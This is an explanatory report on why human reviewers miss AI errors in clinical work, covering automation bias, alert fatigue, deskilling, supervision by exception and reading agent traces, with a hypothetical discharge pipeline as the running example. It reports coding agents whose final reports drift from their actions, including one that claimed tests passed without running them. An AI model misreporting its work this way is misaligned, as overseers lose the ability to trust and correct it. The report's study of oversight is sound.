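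A difference between the tasks may explain why these advanced residents resisted wrong advice while Dratsch's very experienced radiologists often followed it. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave residents the imaging findings in words, so anyone who knew what the words implied could see that the estimate did not fit. The misleading estimates were also far off, by a median of 41 percentage points from the suitable ones. Dratsch's readers had to interpret the image themselves, and a wrong suggestion may change how an uncertain reader sees it. The comparison can't establish this explanation, with only ten residents in each group and fictional cases, but the explanation fits other evidence on how hard the advice is to check.

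*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more the harder its output is to verify independently. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI helps with some medical tasks and not others. During a colonoscopy, a physician can check a mark on the screen by looking at the marked spot, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez treats the explanation as a hypothesis because the trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit.

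Some failures are almost impossible to notice from individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how well a model works across a population. A discharge physician would have the same difficulty if the record reader often picked up old values, because she sees one summary at a time and most of them look fine.

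In the discharge error, a physician who looks at the date of the kidney value needs no special expertise to see that it is too old. When the date is not on the screen, seniority probably gives little protection, because there is nothing for an experienced physician to recognise. Experience may help indirectly if she has learned to look up kidney function before signing for this drug.

### Time and forming a view first

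More time should help reviewers notice errors, but these experiments did not compare reviewers who had more time with those who had less. Time alone is not enough, though. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Spending longer rereading the discharge summary would not reveal the old kidney value either.

Another possible safeguard is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Sánchez proposes a pattern of well-calibrated reliance in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first, then treat the system's output as one more piece of evidence. This is plausible because a physician who has already written down a dose will notice when the draft order gives a different one.

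Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians gave a first diagnosis after reading the admission record, a second after seeing a language model's ten most likely diagnoses, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

Less experienced physicians improved with the model's help, while specialists did not benefit significantly. When the model's list did not contain the right diagnosis, the physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse than before. Making their own judgement first therefore did not fully protect them. We don't know whether it protected them partly, because every physician followed the same sequence and none saw the model's list from the start.

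Requiring clinicians to make a judgement before they see automated advice may also make correct advice less useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. If physicians change their minds less after committing to an answer, they may reject good advice along with bad. A hospital would need to measure both effects to know whether the extra step helps.

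Requiring the discharge physician to enter a dose before she sees the draft order might help mainly because she would have to find out how well the patient's kidneys work. If she checked the laboratory record, she would probably notice that the kidney result was old. If she relied on "renal function normal" in the agents' summary, she would repeat their error. The prompt would therefore have to appear before the summary as well, or require the latest kidney value and its date.

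### Training and explanations

Hospitals often turn first to training, but the trial in Pakistan cannot show whether it works, because all 44 physicians had taken the AI course. Planted errors still lowered their scores, so the course did not fully protect them, but untrained physicians might have done much worse or just as badly. Sánchez therefore argues that the trial does not prove training is useless.

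The advanced residents in the breast-imaging study had training in the clinical subject itself. They resisted wrong estimates far better, but they also had more years of practice, so the difference can't be attributed to the rotation alone. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues doubt that training level alone is a sufficient safeguard. They note that experienced clinicians may also dismiss a correct alert when it conflicts with an impression they have already formed.

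Explanations are meant to let reviewers check the reasoning behind advice. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI advice. The other three groups each received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

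The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those working alone and 7.2 points above those who received the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians identify errors. But the share of wrong diagnoses that the radiologists followed tells a less encouraging story:

| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnoses followed | Correct diagnoses followed |
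|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five diagnoses (first on the list) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who read the full reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. The full-reasoning group did much better than the group with the list, but its advantage over the diagnosis-only group seems to come from accepting correct advice more often and from receiving slightly better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis.

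When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They point out that this removes the cases in which the advice could make the most difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured the reasoning format. The comparison of wrong diagnoses also rests on few cases, because at these accuracy rates GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always the same ones.

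Radiologists were worst at rejecting errors when they saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that seeing five named options may make people less likely to think of a sixth. Their result suggests that putting more text on the reviewer's screen does not necessarily improve the check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

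In the discharge case, the dose checker's explanation could be that the full dose is suitable because the patient's kidney function is normal. The reasoning is sound but relies on an out-of-date test result, so a physician who checked only the logic would find nothing wrong. An explanation that gave the test result and its date would be shorter and more useful.

### Confidence signals

After the mammogram experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed three remedies. A system could show how probable its outputs are, users could learn how it produces them, and hospitals could make sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. A later trial tested a remedy similar to the first.

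In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians were in a control group that saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating for each case, averaged across three language models from different families.

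The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher in diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the AI course because the trial compared physicians with and without the signals. The interval is wide, and a benefit at its lower end would hardly matter. The treatment group received both signals together, so the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure, the traffic light or the combination made the difference. It also scored reasoning on written cases, which does not directly measure how often physicians noticed wrong advice.

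A traffic light can only warn about errors that the models behind it can detect. A written case contains the facts another model needs to detect a wrong diagnosis. If three models rated the discharge order from the agents' summary, they would repeat its error and the light would probably be green, which would give the physician one more reason to sign. If the models received the laboratory record with its dates, they could correctly turn the light red, but so would a simple rule that compares the test date with today's date.

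### From one piece of advice to a chain of agents

Nearly all of these experiments tested one piece of advice from one system. The Stanford tool worked in several steps, but the physicians using it also judged a single draft. In the pipeline, five agents handle the case before the discharge physician receives a summary and an order that agree with each other. The experiments do not measure how that agreement affects her, but it could easily make her more confident than a single suggestion would.

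She also has less to check the advice against than most participants did. The mammogram readers had the images and the physicians in Pakistan had the written cases, so the evidence against the wrong advice was usually in front of them.

Errors were also much more common in the experiments than they would be in the pipeline. Three in ten of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong, as was half of the advice given to the treatment group in Pakistan. In the pipeline, the illustrative 1% error rate per agent makes 4.9% of discharges wrong. Since people become complacent when a system is usually right, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors in the pipeline than in the experiments. But the discharge physician may know her patient from the ward, and a mistake would have real consequences, so she might check more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

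With those reservations, the experimental results can indicate the scale of the problem. Of 9.8 wrong discharges a day, a physician would miss 7.8 if she caught about 20%, as the inexperienced mammogram readers did. She would miss 5.3 if she caught 46%, as the very experienced readers did, and 2.9 if she caught 70%, roughly the rate at which Spitzer's radiologists overrode wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning.

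A human reviewer's average catch rate, like a checking agent's, doesn't show which errors get through. Most of the 2.9 wrong discharges she missed each day could be cases like the anticoagulant patient's.

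## How many cases and steps one person can supervise

In most of these experiments, each clinician judged between five and 60 cases. A reviewer of the discharge pipeline faces 200 a day, nearly all of them correct. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users, reports that healthcare agents currently run under near-total human oversight, so someone has to review all these summaries. A physician may miss an error in the 140th summary of the day that they would have caught if they had reviewed only one.

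### The time that full review takes

Suppose one physician reviews every discharge and spends three minutes on each. The 200 cases would take her 10 hours, with no breaks and no time for her own patients. In three minutes she can read the summary and compare it with the order, but that comparison would not reveal the old kidney value. If she also spent five minutes in each patient's record, the total would be almost 27 hours, or full-time work for more than three people.

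Reviewing the steps too takes even longer. The five agents produce at least 1,000 outputs a day, and reading each for 30 seconds would take over eight hours.

A hospital can divide the work. If 20 physicians each sign 10 discharges, a three-minute review takes each of them half an hour. But each physician then sees a wrong discharge only about once every two days, which is too rarely to notice that the errors have a common cause.

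### Fading attention and rare errors

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied fading attention in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals during long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps for two hours and respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the later half hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

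Most of the decline came early, so a break after two hours would come too late to prevent it. Reading discharge summaries is more varied than watching a pointer, and the reviewer has to make a decision about each one, so her attention may last longer. But Mackworth's participants had 24 jumps an hour to look for, while a reviewer reading 20 discharges an hour sees about one wrong discharge in that time.

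People also miss more targets because they are rare. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and about 30% when only 1% did. They stopped searching sooner when they seldom found anything.

Wrong discharges are also fairly rare in the pipeline, at 4.9% of cases. Reading text differs from searching an image, but reviewers could easily develop the same habit of stopping early.

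### Monitoring a system that is usually right

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people monitor automation. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 80% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. They also monitored much better when they had no other tasks.

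The pipeline's reliability would be fairly constant, and the discharge physician has many other tasks. A hospital would not want to make its agents less reliable, but it can set aside time for review so that physicians don't have to fit it in between patients.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, likewise argues that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Their fieldwork included a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The researchers there examine the agents' outputs and logs afterwards rather than watching continuously, so their experience is better evidence of how hard it is to reconstruct an agent's work than of how attention changes as agents improve.

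The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires current knowledge of what the plant is doing and skills that fade without practice. An operator who has only been monitoring may lack both. As the automation improves, the operator takes over less often and so is less prepared when it does fail.

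Researchers call this up-to-date picture situation awareness. A physician who prepares a discharge herself builds it as she reviews the blood results and decides on the medicines. With the pipeline, she has to build it in three minutes from a finished summary, and in the anticoagulant case the picture she gets is wrong.

### Overridden alerts and routine approvals

Hospitals have found that clinicians override many prescribing alerts when they receive a constant stream of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one large academic medical centre it describes, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission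 that mattered. The centre withdrew the system, and a more selective version produced 75% fewer alerts.

A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and users overrode it 59.6% of the time. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, users explained that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are sensible responses if they followed through.

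*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to dismiss alerts automatically and miss the ones that could prevent harm. The number of alerts may also contribute. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. That study relied partly on self-reports and covered a single point in time, so busy wards could explain both the alerts and the overrides.

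Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another purpose. Some felt no fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A survey could therefore find low fatigue even where staff ignore the alerts.

There is much less evidence about how people approve the actions of AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports of approval fatigue and research on experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and probably work in most cases.

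Approval rates alone would not reveal the problem, because a perfect reviewer of the discharge pipeline would approve 95.1% of cases and one who signed everything unread would approve 100%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also looking at review time. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complex cases take no longer than simple ones, the reviewer may have stopped checking closely. She may also have become faster at reading, so the hospital would need to investigate.

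### Loss of skill

The best-known clinical evidence that skills fade comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps, growths in the bowel. The AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

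The endoscopists' adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a difference of 6.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

Other changes may explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the endoscopists may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits.

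In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" is a better description. If a tool reliably marks polyps, endoscopists may search each frame less closely and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

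A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

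| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval includes a modest decline but not the Polish study's estimate of 0.69. However, the two studies used different measures, and the endoscopists could have gained or lost skill for reasons unrelated to AI over a trial of this length.

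Another difference between the trials is that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore disappear once AI use stops. A hospital that runs its pipeline every day is closer to the Polish situation, so any such loss could persist there.

Both studies measured how well doctors find polyps without AI, not how well they catch its mistakes. It's plausible that a physician who no longer prepares discharges herself will lose the habit of checking kidney function before ordering this anticoagulant, but neither study shows this. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practicing regularly with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it. At 15 to 30 minutes each, writing two discharge summaries a month by hand would take each physician 30 to 60 minutes.

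### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than the colonoscopy researchers and argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. A good overseer needs to know the subject, stay attentive and understand what the system is doing. When agents do the work, she gets less practice at all three, and over time she gets worse at noticing when the agents fail.

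They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and train future versions on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, simplified summaries, which are even harder to check.

Their position paper relies on other people's research, much of it about people who used AI for tasks such as writing an essay rather than people who supervised agents for months. Applying those findings to supervisors is an inference, though a reasonable one given the older experiments on monitoring. The feedback loop is more speculative. It depends on whether a vendor trains its models on reviewers' approvals, which a hospital can ask about before signing a contract. *The Oversight Fallacy* offers only limited independent support, because Samir Passi co-wrote both works.

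Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that search engine users judge the documents they get back, whereas agent users have to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This suggests that adapting to agents will be harder, but not that people can't do it.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. They propose enforced breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and sharing long tasks among several people. Given the earlier experiments, breaks and rotation are sensible choices for a hospital, but the paper does not test how many more errors reviewers would catch as a result.

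### Supervising by exception

If people cannot watch everything, they may do better by looking only at the cases that need them, an approach called supervision by exception. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this, an "AI resident" that prepares low-risk, routine work for clinicians to review, with links to its sources. Clinicians supervise "on the loop", which usually means that they follow the work and step in when necessary, without approving every step. The design also adds deliberate friction at high-risk points. This is an opinion article and gives no evidence that the design works.

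The older experiments give the idea some support. A short list of suspicious cases takes less time to read and contains a larger share of real errors, which should reduce fatigue and the tendency to miss rare targets. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save expert attention for decisions that need human judgement, so the two positions partly overlap.

In the discharge pipeline, an automated flag could choose the cases for review. Suppose it detects 80% of the 9.8 wrong discharges a day and also flags 5% of the 190.2 correct ones. The reviewer then receives about 17 cases a day, of which 7.8 are wrong and 9.5 are correct. More than half of the flags are false alarms, even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, because correct discharges outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one. The table compares this flag with two others, using assumed detection and false-alarm rates for all three.

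| What the flag does | Cases to review a day | Share truly wrong | Time at 3 minutes each | Wrong cases never shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, review everything | 200 | 4.9% | 10 hours | 0 |
| Detects 80%, 5% false alarms | 17 | 45% | 52 minutes | 2.0 |
| Detects 80%, 20% false alarms | 46 | 17% | 2 hours 18 minutes | 2.0 |
| Detects 95%, 40% false alarms | 85 | 11% | 4 hours 16 minutes | 0.5 |

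If the system flags 20% of correct cases, five out of six flags are false alarms, and reviewers may start to dismiss flags the way clinicians dismiss prescribing alerts. A more sensitive flag misses fewer wrong cases but usually produces more false alarms.

Supervision by exception reduces missed errors only if the reviewer checks the flagged cases better than she would have checked all of them. Suppose she catches 70% of wrong discharges when she reviews every case, and misses 2.9 a day. If she reviews only the flagged cases and still catches 70% of the wrong discharges among them, she misses 2.3 a day and never sees another 2.0, for a total of 4.3. To do as well as before, she would have to catch 87.5% of the flagged wrong discharges.

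She might manage this by using the time she has saved. With 17 cases, she could spend ten minutes on each, enough to open the patient's record, and finish in under three hours. At the same pace, 46 cases would take more than seven and a half hours. The flag is more attractive when full review catches few errors. If she catches only 20% of errors when she reads everything, she needs to catch 25% of the flagged errors to do equally well.

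The missed cases could also all be of the same kind. In about 1.9 discharges a day, the record reader is the only agent that makes a consequential error. A flag that missed all of these and caught every other error would still detect 80% of wrong discharges, but patients like the one on the anticoagulant would go home without a second check.

Only about 1% of unflagged discharges are wrong, compared with 4.9% of all discharges, so it is reasonable to spend less time on the unflagged ones. But if the physician still has to sign them, she may take the absence of a flag to mean that no check is needed, which is how errors of omission arise.

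### What physicians and nurses expect

Clinicians already expect agents to create new checking work. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants hoped that agents would reduce paperwork and coordination, and often mentioned discharge management as a possible use. They also expected to spend time monitoring, checking and correcting what the agents did. One nurse said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Mache and colleagues call this oversight work "second-order workload".

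Some participants worried about the mental effort of supervising a system that never stops. A nurse expected to find it hard to stop thinking about work after a shift, because the system would still be running and might need her to intervene. She also feared that people would stop questioning a system because it usually works, which is the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues measured in a flight simulator.

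These are mostly expectations about future systems, from volunteers who heard a standard introduction to agentic AI before answering questions. They can't show whether agents will increase or reduce total work.

Both physicians and nurses expected to remain responsible for what agents do. That responsibility would be especially uncomfortable under supervision by exception, where physicians could sign about two wrong discharges a day without having received any warning. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it. The German participants wanted clear rules about what a system may do alone and what needs human approval. For the discharge pipeline, those rules would have to specify how closely a physician must check an unflagged case before signing it, and allow enough time for that check.

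## Judging a result by reading the agents' trace

A physician with time to check a discharge more closely could open the trace and follow how the agents reached their result. Many agent products show users these traces so they can notice when a step goes wrong. Researchers have tested how well this works by giving people finished agent runs, many of them faulty, and asking whether the results were right. Most participants were students or technology workers, and the tasks involved things like ticket prices and spreadsheets.

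### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

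In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them found the correct answer.

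The other two tasks went better, with one wrong result in nine attempts at ordering a pizza and five in ten at collecting recipes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. These figures count how often a person and an agent failed together, so they do not show what share of the agents' errors people caught.

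The second study asked participants to judge finished runs. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. It tested three shorter displays, with the full trace still available. A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The third display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met.

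| Display | Wrong results identified | Correct results accepted | Average time on a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

This ranking is only suggestive. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a correct result, so the flowchart may have done worst because its two errors were harder to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not balance the study by rotating every task through every display, because they were exploring ideas for a later design. Participants also spent the most time with the requirements list, which may explain some of its advantage.

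In the third study, 12 new participants each judged four results with the ordinary trace and four with a redesigned display. Half of the results in each set were wrong. The redesigned display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to highlighted evidence in the trace. Participants had about five minutes per result and could search the web freely.

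Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Participants who correctly identified a wrong result did so faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a 7-point scale instead of 3.6.

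### The catch rate in the third study

The paper does not state a catch rate for the third study, but readers can calculate one from its results table. Participants made 48 judgements with each display, 24 of them on wrong results. They were right 35 times with the old trace and 37 times with the new display.

With the old trace, participants seem to have rejected two correct results. The table lists an average confidence of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71 for these rejections, which fits one rating of 1 and one of 2. They would then have accepted 22 correct results and caught 35 − 22 = 13 wrong ones. With the new display, they rejected no correct results, so they caught 37 − 24 = 13 wrong ones. By this calculation, the catch rate was 13 out of 24, or 54%, with both displays. The overall confidence averages in the table also fit these counts.

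The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms. With only 24 wrong results per display, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so the study could have missed a real difference between the displays.

The confidence scores are more worrying. With the old trace, participants were much more confident when they accepted a correct result (5.1) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.6), so a hospital could have used low confidence as a reason for a second look. With the new display, the two averages were almost the same (4.7 and 4.8), so low confidence would no longer help identify wrong results.

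### What technology employees can show about clinicians

The third study is good evidence that access to a trace is not enough for reviewers to catch errors reliably. The participants had experience with agents, saw the complete trace with screenshots and could redo the search themselves, yet they missed nearly half of the wrong results. Many did redo the task in the browser, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have reduced the difference between the two displays. A physician can similarly check the patient's record, but then she is relying on the record rather than the trace.

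Results from twelve technology employees do not establish how often clinicians would catch errors. A physician might catch more, because she knows far more about kidney function than most people know about aquarium prices. But she might catch fewer, because she is probably less used to reading agent traces and wrong results are much rarer in her work. She may also have less time than the participants, who spent an average of 221 seconds on each result with the new display.

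### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly. For example, a sensible plan for comparing aquarium passes is to look up the prices, multiply the daily ticket price by the number of visits, and subtract. A reader can approve all of these steps without learning that the agent guessed one of the prices.

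Reading the trace does reveal some errors. One participant noticed that an agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. A missing or strange step is therefore good evidence of an error, but a complete and sensible trace is only weak evidence that the result is right.

The presence of supporting evidence also reassured participants, even when they had not looked at all of it. In the third study, they often checked parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

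The discharge pipeline's trace would look just as reasonable to a physician, and the dedicated dose check might even reassure her.

### Too long to read, too short to show the error

A full trace should contain the faulty step, but it also contains much that is irrelevant to the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps containing evidence a person would need to verify the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three contained such evidence. The rest included page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks. In the first Microsoft study, nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was too wordy, repetitive or hard to follow.

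A summary is quicker to read than a trace but has to leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

The agents' reports left out information that a reviewer needs. About a third of their claims were about outcomes, which are hard to confirm without knowing how the agent checked them. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had searched the test files and never run them.

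The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this by reducing each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading a file or running a command, and comparing the sequences. When an agent followed its plan, its report resembled what it had done. The pattern held after they allowed for the sequences' lengths.

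The comparison is coarse because most reports contained so few claims, and it does not show that the reported outcomes were wrong. A language model extracted the plans and claims. A manual check supported its reading of the plans but not its judgements about whether the logs backed the claims, so the study's conclusions do not rely on those judgements.

A report on the discharge case could be accurate and still mislead the physician. "Dose checked against kidney function" describes both what the dose checker planned to do and what it did. It omits only the age of the kidney function result, which a short report would probably leave out.

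### Other studies of people reviewing agents

Zhang and colleagues also tested a display that tries to avoid both problems. It selects the web pages that an agent relied on, restores the filters and searches the agent used, and highlights the evidence. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit a correct answer of their own. When the agent was wrong, they succeeded in 68% of cases with this display and 61% with source links. Across all tasks, accuracy was 82% with the display and 75% with source links, but the difference was not significant.

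These figures may understate how often participants noticed an error, since someone who spotted it but submitted another wrong answer was still counted as failing. As in the Microsoft study, participants worked faster with the new display and felt more confident, rating their confidence at 6.1 out of 7 on average instead of 4.8. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer.

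Showing people the work one step at a time, instead of at the end, produced a similar pattern. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 participants used a spreadsheet agent that paused after each step and explained its formulas. They described what the agent had done more fully than when they used an ordinary agent. But they completed about the same share of the work correctly (53% with the stepwise agent, 50% with the ordinary one) and found only slightly more problems per session (2.1 compared with 1.8), some of which the tool had flagged for them. Several trusted the stepwise agent more, and one felt less need to check it thoroughly.

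Reading the log of a multi-agent system was also slow work for developers. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), which shares two authors with the Microsoft web-agent studies, tested a debugging tool on failed runs by a team of five agents. Six participants knew from the start that the answers were wrong and had 15 minutes to explain why. They read for about ten minutes before trying any changes, and their explanations were no better with the tool than with a plainer log. Eight others had a list of the errors and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, and two succeeded.

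These developers had far more time per case than a discharge physician would have. But developers may not read everything in their daily work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb.

The clearest exception is *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which turned finished runs into graphs that people could click through. Twenty regular users of agents judged two or three runs each. They recognised that a run was faulty in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 without it. But every run was faulty, so the study did not test whether the graph also made people reject good runs.

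The benefit depended on the kind of error. In one run, an agent should have sent relevant articles to one place and the rest to another, but the prompt had mixed up the two groups. The graph showed the wrong routes, and detection rose from one in six sessions to five in six. In another run, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a European location. With the graph, detection of this error rose only from two in six sessions to three in six.

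This may explain why a graph worked well here while the flowchart did worst in the Microsoft study. A graph can make a missing or misdirected step obvious, but a wrong value, such as the 14-month-old kidney value, can pass through a normal set of steps.

Wu and colleagues also recorded how people checked. Those who looked only at the output recognised the fault in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, recognised it in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own method, so the careful ones may have done better anyway. Still, the difference is large and fits the idea that a reviewer needs something to check the result against.

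### Showing assumptions and missing information

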